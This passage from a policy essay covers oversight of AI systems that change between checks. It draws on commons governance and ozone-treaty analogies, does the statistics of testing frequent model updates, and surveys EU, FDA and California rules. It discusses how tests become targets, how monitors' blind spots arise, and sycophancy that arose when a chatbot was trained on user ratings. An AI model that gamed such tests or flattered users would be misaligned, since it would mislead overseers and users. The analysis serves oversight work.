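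A second comparison involved two poor, mostly Black villages near Chicago that had hardly any money for policing. Chicago spent roughly fourteen times as much on similar districts in the city, yet residents of the villages reported service that was about as good. The Ostroms and their colleagues explained such results partly by a feedback loop between officers and residents. People who know the officers tell them more, and officers who hear more can do more, which gives people a reason to keep talking to them.

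Ostrom's group then studied 80 metropolitan areas and this time found that large units did better at part of the work. The most efficient areas, she said in her Nobel lecture, had many independent departments for patrol and a few bodies for radio communications and crime laboratories. A laboratory needs expensive equipment and specialists whom a village can't keep busy, and its work doesn't require the local knowledge that patrol depends on.

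The early comparisons relied heavily on residents' opinions, and residents can judge an officer's politeness better than whether a detective has missed a link to a crime in the next town. Matching also can't remove every difference between suburban and city residents. But the later results on efficiency support the same conclusion, and they are more useful than a general verdict in favor of one large department or many small ones because they distinguish between tasks.

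In Nepal, a government agency's attempts to improve irrigation may have made it worse. Farmers built and still run most of the country's irrigation systems, while the agency runs others. Ostrom and colleagues collected data on 229 systems and found that about 14% of the farmer-run systems were in poor physical condition, compared with 46% of the agency-run ones. The farmer-run systems also delivered water more reliably to fields at the far end of the canal, even though the agency-run systems more often had professional engineers and permanent concrete dams.

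The dams were part of the explanation. Farmers near the top of a canal can take all the water they want. But when floods wash away their dam of stones and brushwood every year, they need the farmers further down to help rebuild it, and they share the water in return. A concrete dam needs little repair, so the farmers at the top no longer need that help. They take more water, and the farmers at the bottom stop maintaining a canal that brings them nothing. The engineers had calculated how a better dam would affect the water but had not accounted for how the farmers would respond.

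Irrigation systems run by agencies also tend to be larger than those run by farmers and to lie in different terrain, which may explain part of the gap in performance. Wai Fung Lam accounted for physical differences in *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998), and the farmer-run systems still performed better. He and Ostrom later followed 19 systems that had received outside help with construction. They found that new structures alone didn't sustain performance over the long run, which also depended on the farmers' rules, leadership and willingness to work together. This is a reason to avoid outside help that ignores the agreements among farmers, but not outside help in general.

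Ostrom had drawn eight design principles for lasting local institutions from cases like these. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. They also call for governments to leave users free to organise, and for larger systems to build local groups into several levels. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies relevant to the principles and found the principles well supported overall. They split three in two to make them more exact, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the one around the resource.

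The 91 studies weren't a random sample, and researchers are more likely to find an institution that survived than one that vanished. Critics quoted in the review also thought the principles left out important factors, such as outside markets and differences between users. The principles describe what lasting local institutions tend to have in common, but they don't establish that following them will make an institution last.

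The first principle is an immediate obstacle to applying any of this to AI. A canal has a fixed set of farmers who see each other's fields, while people who use a chatbot mostly don't know one another and can't see what it tells somebody else. A school or hospital that uses one system for a defined purpose is a closer match. Work could be divided there as it was between patrol and laboratories, with staff watching for errors in their own setting and a few well-equipped bodies running tests that no hospital can afford. But the staff would need something to bargain with. The farmers at the bottom of the canal got water because the farmers at the top needed their labour, but a developer rarely needs any one hospital.

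### Two global pollutants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Each country gains from using them but shares the damage with everyone else, so local self-government can't solve the problem alone. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with a timetable for cutting production. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have ended about 99% of production of the chemicals on the treaty's list.

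Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol might have attracted the CFC industry, so the treaty banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. Suppose staying out saves a country 3 units but costs it 10 units times the share of the world market that has joined. When a fifth of the market has joined, staying out costs 2 units and is worthwhile. When half has joined, it costs 5 and isn't. Above 30%, joining is the better choice, and each new member makes it more attractive to the next country. Below 30%, the same positive feedback would have led members to leave, so the large early members mattered a great deal. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the switch away from CFCs in poorer ones.

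Firms replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase those down as well. Members can tighten the timetable for chemicals already listed by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so they can respond to new scientific findings without another round of ratification.

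Its members also caught a serious violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air measurements showed emissions of one CFC, which should have been falling towards zero, had instead risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the rise to eastern China. China's government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back. Detecting and tracing the emissions did not require factory inspections, because monitoring stations could measure the gas in the air.

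No one can observe a world without the treaty, so the evidence for its effect comes from models. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That growth rate is an assumption, and some firms would probably have changed their products without the treaty. Still, the measured fall in chlorine and the slow recovery of the ozone layer leave little doubt that cutting production worked.

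In climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments write their own pledges and face no penalty for missing them. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2023.

Costs explain much more of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties than visibility or the number of countries does. Carbon dioxide is as measurable as CFCs, and the same governments took part in both negotiations. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) quotes official estimates that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. The corresponding figures for Kyoto are $325 billion and $12 billion. The climate benefit estimate is surely too low, because it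 counts only benefits to the United States and rests on an early view of the damage from warming. But the figures show why the United States pressed for one treaty and refused the other. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes, whereas almost every industry burns fossil fuel.

Ostrom responded to the climate stalemate by arguing that cities, regions and firms should act without waiting for a world treaty. Many have, but it is hard to tell how much this has reduced emissions, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise, and a factory can move from a strict region to a lax one.

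As with making CFCs, only a few companies can currently train the largest AI models. But these companies have no cheap substitute to sell instead, and a government that gives up a powerful model may fear falling behind a rival. No instrument in another country can detect that someone has copied a model's weights. A treaty on AI would need inspections that the Montreal Protocol could largely do without.

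### Five features that separate the cases

How harm spreads best explains whether having many centres worked well. A village that organises its police badly hurts mainly its own residents, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake. Ozone damage spreads beyond the place that causes it, which removes both advantages. Speed affects the kind of controller needed more than the number. In the futures market, only software acted in time, and it could have belonged to one exchange or to several that shared a rule. Reversibility affects how much an overseer can safely experiment, and visibility affects who can oversee.

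With so few cases, other explanations fit too. The irrigation systems are small as well as local, and the producers of CFCs were few as well as easy to replace. An AI product may also belong in several rows. For example, a music recommender changes within minutes, while its listeners' tastes may take years to shift back.

| Case | Speed | Reversibility | Spread of harm | Visibility | Number of actors | Arrangement with the better record |
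|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Months to years | Possible, often at the price of unemployment | A whole country | High, through published price figures | Millions, with one central bank | One authority that politicians can't easily instruct |
| Flash crash | Seconds to minutes | High, as exchanges can cancel trades | Across linked markets | High for prices, low for who is trading | Thousands of traders on several exchanges | Automatic pauses under common rules |
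| Forest fires | Hours for a fire, decades for fuel | Slow | A region | High for fires, lower for fuel | Several agencies and many landowners | Controlled burning suited to each forest |
| Policing | Minutes to years | Partial | Mostly one district | High for patrol, low for laboratory work | Many departments | Many patrol forces, few laboratories |
| Irrigation in Nepal | A growing season | Usually high | One canal | High, as farmers see the water | Dozens to thousands of farmers | Farmers' own rules, with outside help that respects them |
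| Ozone loss | Decades | Slow but possible | Worldwide | High, through air measurements | Few producers | One treaty with trade limits and a fund |
| Climate change | Decades to centuries | Very low | Worldwide | High for the total, lower for each source | Almost every firm and household | None has yet cut emissions enough |

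## How can a system be monitored when it changes between checks?

Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan could trace illegal CFC production because a CFC is the same gas at every measurement, but an AI product may have changed several times since it was last measured. Suppose each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that later updates leave in place. At Cursor's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, a product that was sound when certified would have an 86% chance of still being sound after a month and a 17% chance after a year.

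Testing the certified version more thoroughly doesn't show how a system will behave after it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected under one model generally can't be used to tell how another would perform in use, because people would respond to it differently. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Morgan (2026), who proposes a governance scheme for companies that use AI, notes that a generative system's output depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves and the context in which it runs. A certificate for the weights alone would not have covered OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy, a change to ChatGPT's standing instructions.

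Logs of real use are not enough to monitor a system between checks. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 5% of conversations about personal crises and 0.5% of all others. If crisis conversations rise from 10% of the total to 20%, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from 0.95% to 1.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. An analyst can find this shift by sorting the log by topic, but she can't tell whether more people would have been in crisis anyway or the chatbot made their troubles worse, because the log doesn't show what would have happened without it.

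Logs can also make a good system look bad. When users trust a medical algorithm, patients with high predicted risks tend to get more follow-up. Imagine 100 patients, half of whom would develop a complication without extra care. The algorithm correctly predicts a 50% risk, doctors provide extra care, and only 20 patients fall ill. In the log, the algorithm seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. If the hospital retrained it on these records, it would underestimate the risk these patients face without extra care. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which discusses this problem, recommends defining the causal effect of interest before monitoring begins, since this determines whether ordinary records are enough or an experiment is necessary.

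### Testing every update

After every update, testers can put the same questions to the new version and an earlier one to detect changes in how the system answers them. An outside authority would need access to each version and notice of each change, including changes to prompts and retrieved documents. Morgan would record the model, data, settings and policies together under one version number so that nobody can alter one of them unnoticed. The scheme is only a design so far, although European law already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

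The arithmetic is discouraging when harm is rare. Suppose the authority wants to detect a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise (the test's power). The number of conversations it needs from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985] ÷ (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation assumes that somebody can judge every answer correctly. If the judge is another AI model that catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of harmless ones, the two versions would appear to give harmful answers 2.88% and 3.32% of the time. Because the gap is smaller and the noise greater, the authority then needs about 24,000 conversations from each version.

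An update every five hours means about 1,750 tests a year. Even if nothing is ever wrong, 5% of them, or about 88, will raise an alarm. About half of these alarms will be for apparent improvements, because the test looks for changes in both directions. Suppose that ten of the year's versions give harmful answers 1.5% of the time. The test will catch about eight of them, but it will also give about 44 false warnings of a rise. Staff who investigate about five false warnings for every real one may stop taking the warnings seriously.

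The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, but a difference must be much larger to count. With 7,700 conversations per version, the power drops from 80% to about 8%, so the authority would probably catch at most one of the ten bad versions. Restoring 80% power takes about 25,000 conversations per version. Milder corrections limit the share of alarms that are false. They keep more power but allow more false alarms.

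The authority would need far fewer conversations if it pooled several updates. It could take about 230 from each version and run one test a week on the total.

| Plan | Conversations a year, both groups | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of catching a rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every update at the 5% level | 27 million | 88 | 80% |
| Same sample, Bonferroni correction | 27 million | 0.05 | 8% |
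| Larger sample, Bonferroni correction | 88 million | 0.05 | 80% |
| One pooled test a week at the 5% level | 0.8 million | 2.6 | 80% if the fault lasts all week |

A weekly test would almost certainly miss a fault that lasted for a single version, since that version makes up only one thirty-fourth of the sample. It can also delay detection by up to a week, which matters if the fault is growing.

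It also matters which earlier version each new version is compared with. Suppose the rate of harmful answers starts at 1% and each update adds 0.001 percentage points. A test of each version against its predecessor will raise alarms barely more often than if nothing had changed, but after 500 updates, or about 15 weeks, the rate will have risen to 1.5%. A test against a fixed reference version would probably detect that increase.

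### Leaving some users on the old version

Fixed questions can't show how real users react. To measure this, a developer can release an update to a random group of users and keep a comparison group on the old version. Both groups experience the same holidays and news, so a lasting difference between them suggests the update caused it. Only the developer can divide users this way, so an authority would have to order the split and obtain the results for each group. The comparison also requires many users. A hospital chatbot that holds 200 conversations a day would need 77 days to collect 7,700 in each group, and at Cursor's pace the developer would release about 370 versions in that time.

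Deployment feedback can also distort the comparison. If both versions keep retraining on everyone's data, each learns from the other's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and looked for it in a test on a large global recommender. The new version promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. People in untreated countries with viewing habits similar to those in treated countries also began to engage more with the promoted content, although nobody had changed their algorithm. Brennan and colleagues concede that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence.

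The bias can even make the worse version win the test. A music service might have two songs, one that 40% of listeners like and another that 60% like. Version A always plays the song with the better record so far. After some bad early luck, A on its own would keep playing the weaker song and please only 40% of listeners. Version B plays a random song a tenth of the time, so it finds the better song and pleases about 59%. In a test with shared data, A learns from B's experiments, always plays the better song and pleases 60%. If the company then releases A to everyone, no version is left to try new songs when they come out.

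*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal happens in a standard model of such systems when the worse version fails because it explores too little. If it fails because it explores too much, the test still picks the better version. The paper also proposes a check that uses the gradual release many companies already practise. If the average result across all users gets worse as more of them move to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

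Developers could train each version only on its own users' data, but this leaves both with less training data, especially the version with the smaller group. Brennan and colleagues mention correcting the imbalance by making the two test groups equal in size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps all the data but weights each record by how likely it was to come from one version's users or the other's. Brennan and colleagues think these probabilities may be difficult to estimate in practice.

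An authority could avoid the problem by having the developer freeze the old version completely, but the frozen model would become more outdated every week, so a long trial would make the update look better than it is. Freezing also doesn't stop the groups from influencing each other outside the software, for example when one group's house prices affect the other's.

### When the experiment retrains the system

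Developers can also make a small random change to the system and measure its effect on people. This is the best way to separate the system's effect from other influences, but if the system is adaptive, the effect of the change may last after the experiment ends.

In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the clips.

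Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, and that it showed them more celebrity content after the reminders revealed that interest. The random assignment makes it credible that the campaign raised use, but their explanation is inferred from patterns in the data, such as which kinds of video took up more of the feed afterwards. The increase is also remarkably large for a campaign that promoted at most one short clip to each person. Even so, the study is a good reason to keep measuring after an experiment ends, and to ask whether a regulator's tests on a live system might enter that system's training data.

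*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a narrower test, OP-AB, which uses interventions to detect whether a model's predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. The basic version gives a single verdict, and the paper outlines another version for continued monitoring.

### Measuring a search engine's power from outside

Experiments on users normally need the company's cooperation, so an authority investigating that company can't easily run them. Performative power, a measure of how much a firm can influence people's behaviour, seemed to have the same drawback. When Hardt and colleagues introduced it, they used a figure from earlier research on search advertising, which found that an advert got about 21% more clicks in the top slot than in the second.

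Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran the experiment without Google's help. They wrote a Chrome extension, which 85 people installed. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied one of seven arrangements, chosen at random. One arrangement left the page unchanged, and the others swapped two of the top three results, hid the adverts and shopping boxes, or did both. A person who repeated a search saw the same arrangement again. The extension did not store what people searched for. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

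The result that Google ranked first normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Adverts and shopping box added | 44% |
| Down one place, with adverts and shopping box added | 66% |

The last three figures are less certain because they come from searches where Google shows a shopping box, only about 3% of the data.

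To estimate performative power from this, we can score each search 1 if the user clicks the result that Google ranked first and 0 otherwise. Moving that result down two places lowers the average score by 0.27, so *P* is at least 0.27. It could be higher, since Google could rearrange the page more drastically than the extension did. The average also misses changes that cancel out, such as when one user switches away from a result and another switches to it.

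The experiment was modelled on a real case, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service over rivals in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission's figures for the United Kingdom had shown a similar loss of clicks from a drop of two places. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If the rival loses about 53% of those clicks when demoted, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's total traffic.

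The experiment also shows why an inspector shouldn't rely on click logs. Under every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks, so if a search engine learned from clicks, they would tend to confirm whatever ranking it already used. In terms of performative prediction, each of these rankings was close to a stable point. Google's order was still better than an arbitrary one, because its top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

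The participants were people the team knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect a person's later searches, so it leaves out slower effects such as a loss of trust. It covers only half of the feedback loop, because it measures how people respond to a ranking but not how their responses then change the ranking.

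Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on Google since, but researchers have used the method on social media. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts posts before they reach a user's X feed and reorders them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used an extension that could both reorder and add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. People who keep the extension may differ from those who remove it, and a browser extension doesn't record what anyone does in a phone app.

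These tools also break when a platform redesigns its pages. *Social-Annotate* (2026) offers an extension that detects such changes and repairs itself, though a researcher would have to check that the repaired extension still measures the same thing. Researchers who work without the company still need consent. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted undisclosed AI-written comments to a Reddit discussion group without asking the community.

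An extension can hide a chatbot's answer or replace it with another model's, but it can't show what the developer's previous version would have replied. An outsider would need access to that version to find out.

Fybish and Susnjak suggest that organisations decide how much monitoring a model needs by placing it on a grid. One axis is how strongly the model affects its own data, and the other is how much benefit or harm results. Measurements of performative power could approximate the strength of the effect. The amount of harm depends on what the model steers people towards, which click counts don't measure.

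### Drift, complaints and outside evaluators

Between experiments, a developer can track the questions a system receives and the answers it gives, and raise an alarm when either moves outside its usual range. This is fast and takes little work, and it revealed that Composer was becoming less likely to edit code. It requires access to the logs, or at least to daily totals. It can show that something has changed, but not why or whether the change is bad.

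An average can also hide changes that cancel each other out. If the rate of harmful answers doubles from 1% to 2% for a tenth of users and falls to 0.89% for everyone else, the overall rate stays at 1%. A limit on the gap in error rates between groups of people, like the one Basir proposes, could catch this. The authority still has to know which groups to compare, and a small group may take months to produce enough conversations to measure its error rate.

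Incident reports cover harms that nobody thought to measure and harms too rare for tests to catch. To be 95% sure that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million conversations without a case. At that rate of one in a million, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily, and a few of the affected users might complain. An authority can collect complaints without the developer's help, but the count is hard to interpret. If reports double after a newspaper story, the harm may have doubled or people may have become more willing to report it. Users rarely know which version they were using, so a report needs an exact time that the developer can match to its version records. People also don't report harms that they can't see, as Kongsilp's simulated customers showed.

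Outside evaluators with continuing access can look for those harms. They can check answers against the facts, try to provoke bad behaviour, and ask the developer why a measure changed. To do this well, they would need new versions before release, old versions for comparison, and the reward signals used in each update. An evaluator who saw only the finished GPT-4o update could have found the sycophancy, but would have had to guess its causes.

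Evaluators depend on the developer, who can limit or delay their access or give them a version that differs from the one users get. They can check for a different version by opening ordinary accounts and comparing the answers. The pace of releases is a harder problem. A team that needs two weeks to examine a version thoroughly can cover about one in 67 of the versions that Cursor could release, so it has to choose which ones to examine, perhaps those that follow a change in the reward or an unexplained drift.

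### When the test becomes a target

Any measure that decides whether a version is released will shape later versions, even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose a version gives harmful answers 1.5% of the time, and the authority's test has an 80% chance of catching it. That version has a 20% chance of passing, but a developer that submits five slightly different versions, all equally harmful, has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. With twenty versions, the chance is 99%. An engineering team can produce this result without cheating if it fixes what it can and resubmits until it passes.

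Direct training on the measure makes the problem worse, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings suggests. An authority can estimate the damage by keeping two sets of questions of equal difficulty, one public and one secret. Suppose a model at first gives harmful answers to 1.5% of the questions in each set, and a few months later to 0.5% of the public questions and 1.4% of the secret ones. Most of the improvement then applies only to the public questions. The secret set also becomes less reliable over time, because every verdict tells the developer a little about its contents. The authority can slow this by limiting resubmissions and regularly writing new questions, which costs money.

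Developers should be allowed to train on a known fault, because otherwise nobody could correct it. It is safer if they use one measure for repairs and somebody else keeps a different one for checking.

### One monitor or several?

Independent monitors who can each raise an alarm miss fewer problems than a single monitor but cause more false alarms. If three monitors each test 7,700 conversations from every version, all three miss a rise to 1.5% only 0.8% of the time, but they raise false alarms on about 250 updates a year.

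If the three monitors pool their conversations and run a single test, they miss the rise about 0.2% of the time and raise 88 false alarms a year, both lower than when they test separately. So if chance is the only source of error, one shared monitor with all the data is better than three separate ones.

The answer changes if a monitor can have a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a given method can't detect the fault at all, for example because all its questions are in English and the fault appears only in Hindi. In that case, collecting more data with the same method won't reveal the fault.

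| Arrangement | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| One shared monitor with pooled data | 10.2% |
| Three monitors using the same method | 10.7% |
| Three monitors with independent blind spots | 2.2% |

Having three organisations monitor the system with the same method is therefore slightly worse than having one, and it costs more. Having three is much safer only if their methods differ, for instance if they use different questions, languages and judges.

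An authority can measure how independent its monitors are by having the developer secretly plant known faults in test versions and recording which faults each monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 28% of the planted faults and their errors are independent, both would miss the same fault about 8% of the time. If both miss the same fault 25% of the time, the second monitor catches very few of the faults that the first misses.

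## Which institutions could govern such systems, and what does each need to work?

When a monitor finds a fault, someone must be able to make the developer fix it. Laws, audit schemes and voluntary promises link monitors to people with that power in different ways. For each, it helps to ask who sees the data, how fast anyone acts, who can stop the system, and how a company could capture or evade the arrangement. By early December 2026, legislators had approved several of the most relevant laws, but many of the main duties had not taken effect.

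### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning feedback loops by name. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must remove or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the article could apply to a lender whose system learns only from the applicants it approved.

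The article's scope is narrow. It concerns biased outputs, so it doesn't clearly cover a loop that makes a product more flattering or habit-forming. An explanatory passage in the Act describes adaptiveness as self-learning while a system is in use, which may exclude a scorecard that the lender retrains offline once a year. Music recommenders and coding assistants aren't on the high-risk list.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its use, including, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems. These data go to the provider. National authorities can demand documents and training data, and in some circumstances source code. They can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system within at most 15 working days. A product that changed at Cursor's fastest pace would go through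 about 100 versions in that time.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider described in its original assessment don't count as substantial. Providers carry out that assessment themselves for most uses on the list, so a company can often decide, without outside approval, which changes won't require a new assessment.

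None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A product that changes in thousands of small steps could stay exempt for years if authorities judged each step separately.

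The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are stronger and already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The Commission can therefore both measure and intervene, which neither the research institute nor the consumer regulator in the control-theory example could do.

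The Commission still has to know what to ask for, because it doesn't get a continuous feed of logs or reward signals under the Act. Its strongest powers concern systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among these risks, but a chatbot that accidentally learned to flatter people doesn't fit that category well.

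### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a process for medical devices that change. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

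In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated an early form of the idea with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the start of a dangerous decline. The maker expects to retrain it to reduce false alarms. A plan for this monitor might look like this (the figures are invented).

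The maker first describes the changes. It will retrain the software on recordings from more hospitals, but it won't add new kinds of signal or extend the monitor to children.

The protocol then sets the conditions for release. The maker uses some patients' recordings only for testing, never for training. A new version must catch at least 90% of real declines in every age group, and it must give no more false alarms than the version the FDA originally cleared. The maker sends the new version to a few hospitals first, tells their staff what has changed, and restores the old version if the new one performs worse in use.

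Finally, the maker assesses the risks. Fewer false alarms would help nurses take each alarm seriously, but retraining could make the monitor miss rare kinds of decline. The maker has to consider each change alone and how several changes might interact.

Suppose the cleared version catches 92% of declines and gives 12 false alarms per hundred days of patient care. The maker can release a retrained version that catches 93% and gives 8 at once, as long as it records the change. It can't release one that catches 88% and gives 5, even though nurses would welcome fewer false alarms. The maker needs a new review if it wants to promise a warning 15 minutes before a decline begins, because the FDA never judged that claim. The FDA can act against a maker that departs from its plan and can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious injury or death.

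The plan removes most of the delay for expected changes. Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared also guards against slow drift.

Deployment feedback can still spoil the test data. When nurses respond to an alert and prevent a decline, the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records, much as extra care made the medical algorithm described earlier look wrong. If the maker retrains on these records, the monitor will learn not to alert staff to patients like those it helped to save. An approved plan would repeat this mistake with every update unless its protocol required clinicians to judge the signals recorded before treatment.

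A general chatbot would be much harder to cover. The FDA clears a device for a stated use and can check whether a change stays within that use, whereas people use a chatbot for homework, legal questions and companionship. A plan could still set limits on particular measures, for instance by allowing updates only while the chatbot agrees with mistaken beliefs less than 5% of the time. But someone would have to choose those measures, and OpenAI's tests before its April 2025 update didn't include one for sycophancy.

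### Private regulators under public licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed instead that a government set the results it wants and let private regulators compete to find ways of achieving them. For example, it might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, license several private regulators, and require every car company to hire one. The regulators could write their own rules and build their own monitoring software. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to meet the target.

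The proposal could bring in technical staff whom a government can't afford, and different regulators might miss different problems. But companies choose and pay their regulator, so they have a reason to look for a lenient one. The main protection against this is the government's threat to withdraw licences.

That threat depends on results that the government can observe. Car accidents are common enough to count, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the worse regulator still has a 95% chance of a clean record. A regulatory market therefore seems better suited to frequent, measurable harms, unless the government also inspects how the regulators work.

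How private regulators are paid also affects how well they work. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses game theory to model companies and private regulators that gradually copy whichever strategies pay best. In the model, paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies worked badly, because companies adjusted to how hard the regulators looked, and regulators then had little reason to improve their methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would then need its own way to discover what they missed.

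### What California signed

California's Senate Bill 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have protected a developer from civil claims for harm its model caused, so developers would have had a strong reason to buy one. Critics could reasonably worry that the private bodies would compete to sell immunity.

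By January 2026 the bill centred instead on a new state commission on AI standards and safety. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes this commission and names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety.

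The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 left out the immunity and the commission. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. These auditors can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor security.

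The law provides for independent auditors, but nobody needs an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. In a lawsuit over harm from a system, an audit under the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, presents the law as the first state framework for independent safety assessments. That is a fair description of its provisions for auditors.

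The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, and rivals may point out one another's evasions. But the companies share an interest in criteria they can all meet easily.

On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, a companion law that regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or carry out audits the law covers, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

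An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the signed law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward still has a reason to be lenient. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running a 2025 version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

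### What Illinois requires

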